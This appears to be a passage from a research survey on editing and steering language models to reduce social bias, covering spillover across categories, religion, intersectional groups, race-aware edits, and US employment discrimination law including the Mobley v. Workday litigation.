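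A score of 50 percent would mean steering had not affected the other values. The corrected version scored well below that, so it made the model give those values less emphasis. The correction controlled the activations exactly but not the text, probably because the later layers combine the directions in ways the Gram matrix does not describe.

Researchers can also underestimate the overlap if they compare probe directions rather than steering directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions from probes that detected the four values had cosines below 0.20 with one another, while directions from three standard steering methods had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. Probes for gender and race could likewise be nearly perpendicular even when steering one category strongly affects the other.

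### How often other categories get worse

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* is the broadest test of whether reducing bias in one social category affects others. It applied four techniques to ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion and professions in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. One technique removed a direction from a single layer, and another did so from the last five layers. The third, BiasEdit, edited the model's weights, and the fourth used a prompt.

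The study scored every edited model on all four categories with ICAT, which combines how much a model stereotypes with how well it recognises sensible text. The score for the intended category improved significantly in 20.6 percent of cases (about 33 of 160), while scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5 percent (about 151 of 480). For example, edits aimed at race lowered the average score for professions by 3.20 points.

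The paper attributes this harm to entangled representations of the categories. Some of it is probably general damage to the model, because two of the techniques set projections to zero, and general damage also lowers ICAT. Removing random directions for comparison would show how much of the harm is related to gender or race. The techniques also varied in how often they reduced stereotyping in the intended category, from 35 percent of runs for the single-layer edit to 72.5 percent for BiasEdit.

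Ordinary training, as opposed to editing a direction or chosen neurons, can also spill over to groups it didn't target. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on BBQ questions about gender using direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

Over all questions, accuracy rose in every category. The picture was different for BBQ's ambiguous questions, those whose text doesn't contain the answer. The table shows the change in accuracy on these questions, in percentage points:

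| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (new questions) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

Results for physical appearance got significantly worse in all three models, while those for disability and sexual orientation got significantly worse only in Llama. Results for race and religion did not get worse in any of the models.

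Llama's accuracy on appearance questions that have an answer rose from 68 to 88 percent. Training may simply have made the model more likely to name a person, which would raise accuracy when the text supports an answer and lower it otherwise. Accuracy alone does not show whether the new errors followed stereotypes, such as those about overweight people.

Spillover can also be helpful. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to use five strategies for counteracting cognitive bias, with gender as the only training category. All five also reduced bias in categories left out of training. Training a model to check its reasoning may carry over more easily than training it on correct answers about gender, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove this.

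### Religion

Religion showed both the largest harmful and the largest helpful spillovers in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. The paper suggests that Western training texts closely link religion with ethnicity, gender roles and professions. But its test had only 78 items about religion, compared with 976 about race. One changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion and 0.1 for race, so large swings for religion would be likely even if its links to other categories were no closer than theirs to one another.

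Few researchers have edited how a model represents religion. BiasEdit brought Llama-3-8B's stereotyped choices about religion close to the ideal 50 percent, but by equalising the probabilities the model gives to paired sentences. The direction edits in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* removed a single direction for religion, although hiding the differences among five religions can require removing up to four directions.

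In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made a steering vector for each of eight BBQ categories in Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. They built each vector from 300 questions, pairing a more stereotyped answer with a less stereotyped one. Accuracy rose least for religion, from 51.2 to 58.0 percent, compared with 53.0 to 67.0 percent for gender. On StereoSet, the vectors improved ICAT for gender and race but lowered it for religion from 87.6 to 83.5. A prompt asking for fair answers did better on BBQ's religion questions, at 65.7 percent, but it cut the model's MMLU score from 50.7 to 34.4 percent, while the vectors cut it only to 46.8 percent.

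*Painless Activation Steering* (2025) also reports gains of 2 to 5 percentage points for religion on BBQ, depending on the version of its method. These methods steer a model towards better answers on a benchmark, so the results don't show what would happen if an edit made the model's representations of Islam and Christianity indistinguishable.

An edit for religion would put more knowledge at risk than one for gender. A religion includes beliefs, practices and rules, and a model needs to know them to be useful. Someone cooking for a Muslim guest during Ramadan needs to know when the guest may eat. A nurse should know that many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, but should ask the patient instead of assuming. An observant Muslim looking for a mortgage may want one without interest, but a model that offers such a mortgage to everyone called Muhammad is stereotyping. Moving every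 activation to the midpoint between two religions could weaken the model's knowledge of religious rules along with its assumptions about who follows them.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) calls for a way to distinguish appropriate differences in how models treat religions from inappropriate ones. It also cites earlier research in which fine-tuning corrected openly biased answers about Muslims, but bias remained in answers to prompts with common Muslim names.

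Stereotypes about a religion could be hard to separate from accurate knowledge about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* counted how many sparse autoencoder features each of five religions shared with prompts about terrorism. Islam shared the most in all five models, between 9 and 22 percent above the average, but the counts are small. In Llama-3.1-8B, Islam shared 12 features and Christianity 11. The texts that activated the religious features also linked Hinduism and Buddhism with Asia and Islam with the Middle East, which is largely accurate. Switching off the features for Islam could therefore remove knowledge of geography as well as the link to terrorism.

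*MIRAGE* (2026) offers a suitable test for a future edit. Each of its prompts about a Muslim has a counterpart that differs only in a name, a word for the person's identity or an item of dress. Researchers could check whether the edited model's responses to the two prompts treat people equally, then test separately whether it still answers questions about Muslim rules on fasting, diet and prayer correctly.

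### Black women and other combined categories

A model can treat Black and white people equally on average, and women and men equally on average, but still treat Black women worse than white women. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024) traces this concern to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In 1989, Crenshaw argued that discussions of race discrimination tend to focus on Black men and discussions of sex discrimination on white women, leaving out Black women. Suppose a model recommends these shares of four equally large and equally qualified groups:

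| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 60% |
| White | 60% | 40% |

The average is 50 percent for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men, so separate tests for race and gender would find nothing.

An edit that corrects for race and gender separately can miss a signal that depends on the combination of the two. Karvonen and Marks correct the average difference between Black and white and between male and female. A signal that Black women share with white men, but not with Black men or white women, creates neither difference, so correcting those differences does not target it. Treating the four combinations as separate groups and equalising all their averages would remove the signal, but would require up to three directions instead of two and labelled texts for every combination. Karvonen and Marks leave combined categories to future research.

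Real models show such patterns. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured net bias in decisions for combinations of gender and race, with Muslims listed as one of the racial groups. In Gemma-2-9B, white women scored 17 points lower than white men. The gap was 6 points for Muslim women and 3 for Black women, while Asian women scored 6 points higher than Asian men. No uniform correction for gender could close all of these gaps. Scores for single combinations are based on fewer cases than overall scores, so some of the variation may be noise.

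*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a similar contrast in stories about people in different occupations. The disparity for gender was about 2 percent, but the disparities for ethnicity, alone and combined with gender, exceeded 10 percent. *HInter* (2025) automates the search for such cases by changing two attributes of a person at once and comparing the model's answers. It found biases in GPT-3.5 that testers miss when they change one attribute at a time.

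Steering has had some success with combined categories. *Painless Activation Steering* improved results on BBQ's questions about race and gender together by 1 to 16 percentage points, depending on the setup, and on its questions about race and social class together by 0 to 6 points.

### Other languages

Most of these edits were built and tested in English, although bias also appears in other languages. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models simulated debates between followers of different religions. The Christian side won disproportionately often whether the prompt was in Arabic, English or Russian.

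An English edit might work in other languages if the model represents a category in much the same way in all of them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides a way to measure how much of steering's effect carries over. It compares the model with and without steering in each language, then divides the average effect in four other languages by the effect in English to get the retention. If steering improves a score by 10 points in English and by an average of 6 in the other languages, the retention is 0.6. Each language has its own baseline because a model may already be more biased in one language than in another.

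Related work on cultural facts gives some reason to doubt that edits carry over widely. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tried to make a model favour answers that suit the relevant culture over English-centred ones. On choices outside the original benchmark, prompting raised the share of culturally suitable answers to 86 percent across three languages, while steering had a much narrower effect.

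Even a perfectly retained edit could miss stereotypes that English-speaking countries don't share. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* acknowledges that StereoSet reflects the norms of the modern English-speaking world and that the associations it counts as stereotypes may not apply everywhere. An edit fitted to StereoSet has the same limit. Editors would need texts and tests from each society where people will use the model, written by people who know that society's stereotypes.

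## Making the model more aware of race instead of less

Most edits try to weaken a category or block its influence. Some researchers think this can backfire. They argue that a model trained not to stereotype Black people can apply that training only when it detects that a text is about Black people, so hiding race may disable the protection. They propose strengthening the model's representation of race or of what counts as prejudice.

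### "Black" as a race and as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, studied alignment, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and its developer's norms. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment on 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that, for example, "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". An implicit prompt lists "grenade" and "walkman" and asks the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives.

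The table shows how often the model linked "black" with the negative word:

| Prompts | Before alignment | After alignment | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment made the model reject the stereotype when a prompt stated it but follow it more often when a prompt did not. The models always gave their most likely answer, so a slight preference for pairing "black" with "grenade" counted as much as a strong one. The rise to 91.4 percent therefore shows that the preference held for more of the word pairs, but it may not have grown stronger.

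Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" in a word list as colours, and so does not apply what it learned about race. When they told the model to treat the words purely as colours, the rate was 93.6 percent, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5 percent.

They then looked inside the 8-billion-parameter version. They gave it a question asking whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activation with the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt. Their race-blind score is

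(change in probability of "color") − (change in probability of "race")

averaged over the layers that supplied the activations. A positive score means that the activation pushes the answer towards colour.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

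The aligned model seems to represent the two words as colours, since they score the same whether or not the prompt calls them colours. It is less clear that alignment removed an earlier awareness of race. Sun and colleagues interpret the unaligned model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represents both meanings. But even a name like DeShawn barely moved those scores, so the model may just be bad at answering the question.

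In another test, the researchers had the models describe their own activations for "black" and "white" in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74 percent less often than the unaligned model's, which supports the researchers' account. On explicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 60 percent less often, even though alignment reduced bias on those prompts.

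### Whether the association is racial

If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "grenade" may not be racial bias. Rifles and pistols are more often black than white, and English has long used "black" for gloom and wrongdoing, as in "black mood" and "blacklist". A person sorting the same words by colour might well give the same answers. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is sensible for judging how readers will interpret a chatbot's text, but it makes the 91.4 percent weak evidence about how the model would treat a Black person.

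The result for names is better evidence, and it points the other way. A rate of 38.5 percent is below the neutral 50, so unless the model left many of those prompts unanswered, it attached the negative words more often to white-associated names. Recognising race therefore replaced a large bias in one direction with a smaller one in the other.

Dialect is a clearer case of hidden bias than words like "black", which can also mean a colour. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect implied it. It also reports that reward models, which score answers during alignment, tend to give lower scores to text in African American Language. If so, alignment could teach the model this bias directly, without making it less aware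 of race.

Researchers also disagree about how much alignment contributes to covert bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) concludes that alignment reduces overt bias and does not appear to affect covert bias, which is a weaker claim than saying alignment makes covert bias worse. The issue also extends beyond race. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares explicit and implicit bias across seven kinds of task and nine kinds of bias, including caste bias.

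### Putting race back in

To test whether awareness of race reduces the bias, Sun and colleagues recorded the aligned 8-billion-parameter model's activations for the words "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white". They then replaced the original activations with these while the model answered implicit prompts. The average rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. For weapons it fell from 90 to 57.5 percent, for unpleasant words from 100 to 75, and for guilt from 100 to 82.5.

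The insertion worked best in early layers, such as 5 to 14 of the model's 32, and did little after layer 18. By then, attention heads may already have copied the colour meaning to later tokens.

Damage to the model could also have moved the score towards 50. Inserting the activations for two unrelated words at the same layers would show how much of the improvement depends on race. The samples were also small, with 40 prompts for each kind of word, and the change for guilt comes from only seven answers.

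Sun and colleagues also trained the model's weights, using an adapter and 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to people. The table gives the results in percent. The BBQ column is the share of biased answers on 1,080 questions about Black and white people, and the last column is the share of responses that never gave a clear answer:

| Layers trained | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | BBQ | No answer |
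|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 61.1 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| 1–20 | 42.3 | 11.5 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| 21–32 | 58.7 | 15.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| All | 42.4 | 0.5 | 31.1 | 16.8 |

Sun and colleagues call training the early layers the most effective option for implicit bias because it produced the lowest rate. But their own ideal is 50, and 42.3 is only slightly closer to it than 58.7. The better reason to prefer the early layers is that the model kept answering questions and did best on BBQ.

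The fall in explicit bias matters most for their argument, because it suggests that a stronger representation of race need not make a model more openly prejudiced. However, the training examples did more than define two words. In one, Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on such sentences learns to talk about discrimination, and that alone might change its answers. Training on neutral sentences about Black and white people, such as census figures, would separate this effect from that of a stronger representation of race.

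### Strengthening what the model knows about bias

A model can correctly answer that believing one race is better at solving problems is prejudiced, and still complete a sentence with a stereotype. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents KnowBias, a method meant to close this gap. It finds the neurons that help the model recognise bias and amplifies them while the model does other tasks.

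To find the neurons, Pan and colleagues use 45 yes-or-no questions that combine five topics, three categories (gender, race and religion) and three forms of question. In one form, the question is, for example, whether race influences problem-solving skills, and the right answer is no. In the other two, the question is whether it is racially biased to believe that one race has better problem-solving skills, put in two different wordings, and the right answer is yes. The researchers use integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. KnowBias selects neurons that score at least 10 percent of the highest score on enough of the questions, and combines the selections from the three categories.

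KnowBias selects only 138 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (0.03 percent of the total), 384 in Llama-3.2-3B and 723 in Qwen3-4B. It doubles their values in the Llama models and multiplies them by 3.5 in Qwen.

In Llama-3.2-3B, amplifying these neurons raised the combined StereoSet score, ICAT, from 70.0 to 85.9 for gender, from 74.9 to 80.8 for race and from 62.0 to 72.0 for religion. These figures come from the part of StereoSet in which the model chooses the next sentence. Amplifying the same number of random neurons raised the gender score only to 71.1.

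The neurons do not seem to be specific to race. Those found with race questions alone raised the gender score to 85.5, slightly more than those found with gender questions. KnowBias therefore seems to amplify a general judgment that stereotypes are wrong, rather than making the model more aware that a text is about Black people. The method is unlikely to have just picked out neurons that favour "yes", the right answer to most of the questions, because neurons found using only questions with the answer "no" also raised the gender score, to 83.4.

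In all three models, KnowBias had a better average rank for reducing bias than seven other methods, though some individual scores got worse. In Qwen, the ICAT score fell from 74.4 to 72.1 for race and from 74.5 to 71.1 for religion. On CrowS-Pairs, another benchmark with an ideal of 50 percent, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for stereotyped sentences about religion rose from 57.3 to 62.1 percent.

Accuracy on four reasoning tests fell by at most 3.8 points, and in Llama-3.2-3B it rose on three of the four. BiasEdit, which edits the model's weights, damaged general ability far more in the same comparison. Its edit for race cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, from 51.0 to 25.2 percent, about the level of random guessing.

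The edit may damage factual knowledge more than those tests show. In a StereoSet example about African people, the original model assigned 95 percent probability to "Most of the people at the meeting are black" and 4 percent to "They are very wealthy". After the edit, each had about 50 percent. This scores as an improvement on StereoSet, but the first sentence would often be true of a meeting in Africa.

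### Differences a model should recognise

A model sometimes needs to treat groups differently to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues tested whether models do this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, using eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions have different right answers for different groups, and the other half have the same right answer for every group. Four sets are *descriptive*, meaning that facts or law settle the answer, and four are *normative*, meaning that the answer depends on a value.

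One legal question concerns a clothing shop that bans head coverings for employees. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a hijab is different. Another set of questions is about which religious groups could reasonably seek asylum from persecution. The answer in the key is Protestants rather than Catholics for Mexico in 2014, and neither Christians nor Buddhists for Cambodia. A normative question might be whether it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist or that an atheist is. The answer in the key is the Muslim, on the principle that an assumption does more harm when it matches an existing stereotype.

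Unwanted differences are those a model draws where the group has no bearing on the answer. To capture both kinds, Wang and colleagues use two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of different-treatment questions on which the model picks the right group. If *A* is the number of those correct answers, and *W* is the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group, *contextual awareness* is

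*A* / (*A* + *W*)

A model that picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the questions that don't, scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on the other new measure. A model that always answers "treat them the same" scores zero on difference awareness. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B had almost perfect scores on two older fairness benchmarks in 2024 but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either new measure.

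Wang and colleagues then added four published debiasing prompts to three of their larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and models reversed some correct factual answers. One model had answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. In January 2025, Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China after a user told it not to rely on stereotypes.

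This is partly because the models were following instructions, since one of the prompts states that considering any protected characteristic is illegal. But prompts that urged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions and generally lowered contextual awareness. The prompts changed how often the models distinguished between groups, but did not make them better at doing so only when appropriate.

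There is less evidence on internal edits. Pan and colleagues ran one of the normative sets on Llama-3.2-3B. BiasEdit lowered difference awareness from 0.24 to between 0.20 and 0.22, depending on the category it targeted. KnowBias raised it to 0.33, the score expected from guessing, and raised contextual awareness from 0.23 to 0.47. These two scores imply that the original model wrongly singled out a group on about 800 of the 1,000 equal-treatment questions, and the KnowBias version on about 360. Most of the gain therefore came from correctly treating groups equally.

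In five models that Wang and colleagues could compare before and after instruction tuning, both scores improved. This seems to conflict with the claim that alignment makes models blind to race. Both findings can be true if the blindness arises only when a prompt leaves it unclear whether it is about people, because Wang and colleagues' questions name the groups.

A model that recognises a group must still work out whether the difference matters. Zhang and colleagues found that having models decide this before answering usually helps, but the models often decided without considering the case. On questions about affirmative action, half of which call for different treatment, eight of their ten models said more than 96 percent of the time that a difference mattered. In two of the four question sets, supplying the correct decision had little effect on the final answers. Strengthening a race direction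 would not supply this judgment, because the direction carries information about who a text describes but not about whether their race is relevant.

### When the task is to ignore race

Editing a model to be more aware of race can't reveal an applicant's race if the résumé already states it. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, using résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Aligned models selected Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical white ones and women 13 percent more often than men. They selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often.

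In ten comparisons of the same model before and after alignment, alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent, from roughly 2 percent to 10 percent. But nothing in the résumés had much effect on the unaligned models' choices, and alignment also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to qualifications, the weight on race therefore grew by between 13 and 53 percent.

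These models already responded to race. In Olmo-3-32B, the researchers changed a candidate's stated race from white to Black and measured how far the final activation moved towards choosing that candidate. Alignment increased this movement. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that the aligned Llama model clearly represented names as racial. Making such a model even more aware of race would not address the problem and might widen the gap.

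The results for disability are harder to explain with the theory that recognising a group triggers protection. The résumés stated disability as plainly as race, yet alignment more than doubled the penalty for it. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a reason in the safety portion of Olmo-3's alignment data and found that examples advocating equal standing were 40 percent rarer for disabled people than for racial groups. Recognising a group may help only if training has also taught the model how to respond to it. If the model has learned a bad response, an edit that amplifies recognition would amplify that response too.

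For a hiring decision that should not depend on race, the direct solution is to remove race's influence, as Karvonen and Marks did with the midpoint edit. Critics of colour blindness reply that ignoring race hides the effects of past discrimination, and Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who ignore history find it easier to blame unequal outcomes on innate differences. This objection is serious when studying who gets hired or deciding where to advertise a job, but weaker when comparing two résumés. An employer who wants to consider race when comparing résumés should choose how much weight to give it instead of relying on the 8 percent advantage in these models, which was nobody's stated policy.

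### Matching the edit to the question

Neutralising a category is suited to decisions about individuals that the category should not affect, such as how much to offer for a used car or whom to interview. It is most suitable when the person's group is easy to infer, because the model is then likely to use that information. The model needs the category intact to answer questions about law, religious practice, history or the harm a remark might do. It also needs the category to identify discrimination, because it can't detect that one group fares worse if it can't distinguish the groups.

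Strengthening a category is the least proven option. It makes most sense where a model responds well to a group named in the text but badly to the same group when it is only implied, as in the research on dialect. A good test would insert race-related activations while a model judges speakers of African American Language, then check whether its judgments move closer to those of speakers making the same statements in Standard American English. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for this kind of edit rests mainly on an ambiguous word. Strengthening knowledge of bias, as KnowBias does, has broader support on benchmarks, but Pan and colleagues did not test it on real résumés or patients.

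Some researchers hope that a single edit can remove information about a group where it is irrelevant and keep it where it matters. *BioPro* (2025) describes a projection for models that handle both images and text. It aims to remove the link between a kitchen and a woman but keep gender in cases such as some medical descriptions. Language models would need something similar, because an employer may want the same model to score an applicant without regard to religion and then explain whether the company must let that applicant wear a hijab at work. Switching an edit on for the first question and off for the second works if the recruiter asks them separately. If the applicant mentions the hijab in a cover letter and the recruiter asks both questions at once, someone has to split the task before any edit can help.

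## What the law asks of those who edit a model

In the United States and the European Union, an employer who rejects an applicant because of race generally breaks the law, even if a language model recommended the rejection. It is less clear whether the companies behind the model are also liable, and whether someone who edits the model to prevent such rejections is unlawfully taking race into account. Most of the relevant laws do not mention activations or weights, so applying them to an edit takes some inference.

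### Who should be liable

Ma and colleagues argue that the law should hold deployers liable for biased decisions, because racial bias depends partly on the setting. A developer could fix the model once for every user if the same few neurons caused bias everywhere. But if the bias differs between buying a car and saving for school fees, the developer would have to anticipate every use, often without the private data needed to measure the bias there. The deployer has chosen the use and can test the model in it. They make an exception for developers that can get data about the deployer's use.

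The strength of this argument depends on the edit. Ma and colleagues' edit lost much of its effect in new settings, and they caution that their conclusions are tied to their method. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit worked across several employers and prompts without adjustment. If a developer can make such an edit once for all its customers, then by Ma and colleagues' reasoning, the duty would fall on the developer.

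Many deployers also cannot edit the model, because they can reach it only through the developer's server. Liability might still lead such an employer to remove names, switch models or demand an edit from the developer, but a small firm with a standard subscription has little bargaining power.

Deployers have one advantage over developers because they know which prompts they will use. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, large gaps appeared only after the prompt described the employer, so a developer who tested a plain prompt would have missed them. The evidence favours having developers build the edit and deployers test it on their own prompts and applicants.

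### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case is against Workday, a company that stands between the developer and the employer. Workday sells recruiting software that, among other things, compares applications with job postings. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers after he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and received no offers.

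In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software disproportionately harmed applicants by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

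In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of people. Lin treated the software as a unified policy and rejected the argument that its effects varied too much between employers. In March 2026, she confirmed that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring claims about a practice's unequal effects (HR Dive, 2026).

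*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a June 2026 ruling that matters more to software makers. Judge Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed and held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants from other states can also bring claims under the law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

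In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests that the plaintiffs wanted from Workday, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by publishing a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. A company could presumably announce that it had edited a model and tested the result, but keep the figures secret in the same way.

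The magistrate judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' data about applicants and so did not have to produce it. This supports part of Ma and colleagues' argument, since a supplier may have no right to the data it would need to measure bias in a particular use.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each one switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

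Workday's argument resembles the claim that bias depends on context. If Lin accepts it, applicants may have to sue over one job at a time, even if the software is biased in the same way for every customer. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and there is little evidence on age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

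Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or even identify race, age or disability. But a language model can pick up race without being trained to, as the models in the hiring experiments did from names and colleges.

### Treatment and impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, religion, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it.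 The applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

An edit can fix the first problem without fixing the second. In the earlier example of a model that recommends everyone who has run an organisation before, the applicant's name makes no difference, but the model selects women at half the rate of men. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. The employer would then have to show that the job requires this experience, and erasing gender from the model would not help to show that.

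If the model does respond to the name, an applicant could argue that a tested edit was the less harmful alternative, provided that the edit closed the gap and the model still picked suitable candidates. This argument is an inference from the general rule, and it would be harder to make against an employer who cannot access the model's internals.

Counterfactual pairs resemble the test for disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that one can find out whether a trait caused a decision by changing that trait alone and seeing whether the outcome changes. A claimant usually also has to prove intent, which is difficult if nobody designed the model to favour a group. An employer who kept using the model after such a test showed that the trait changed the outcome would be in a weaker position.

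The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that white applicants and men can bring these claims on the same terms as anyone else. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black applicants and women, but an employer has a legal reason to close such gaps whichever group they favour.

### Whether an edit is itself discrimination

A researcher has to sort texts by race to find a race direction, and the midpoint edit then shifts the two groups' averages in opposite directions. An opponent could argue that this treats applicants differently by race.

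The midpoint edit is better compared to covering the name on a résumé. Someone has to find the name to cover it, and a long name takes more ink than a short one, but the reader then judges every applicant without it. The edit uses the same formula for everyone and needs no label for the applicant's race while the model runs. If it works, changing the applicant's race no longer changes the decision, which is what the *Bostock* test checks for.

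Other edits are harder to defend. Title VII forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, religion or sex. Steering one group's activations to match another's requires the software to identify who belongs to which group and then change only one group's results. That looks much more like a forbidden adjustment, although a court would first have to decide whether a model's assessment of a résumé counts as a test. An edit tuned until each group had the same interview rate would face similar objections.

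The timing of an edit may matter too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few Black candidates would have qualified. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. By analogy, an employer is on safer ground editing a model before it scores anyone than re-editing it after seeing the scores.

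Legal scholars disagree about whether to start by treating race-aware design as affirmative action. Jason Bent does so in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) and concludes that the law leaves room for it. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this is the wrong starting point, because some of the many ways designers can take race into account discriminate against nobody, and only the others need the special justification that affirmative action requires.

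Kim's approach suits the midpoint edit better because the edit gives no group a preference. It also became more important in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That ruling did not concern employers or software, but it makes a defence based on affirmative action riskier. A developer who can show that an edit only removes a preference needs that defence less.

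### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, told its staff to close all investigations based on such claims. Maatman and colleagues report that an Amazon driver sued to have an investigation reopened and lost in November 2025 because the court held that she had no standing to challenge the EEOC's decision to close it. She could still sue Amazon herself. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* adds that the EEOC, which had supported Mobley earlier in the case, later deleted its guidance on measuring the unequal effects of hiring software.

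The law has not changed, so private claims like Mobley's can continue. But an employer now has less reason to fear a federal investigation over unequal outcomes than over unequal treatment. That favours edits that make a model ignore race over edits that aim for equal selection rates.

A second order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", from July 2025, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't regulate private employers. It requires the models to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology, which it describes as including distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often groups appear in a model's output, and discriminating by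 race or sex.

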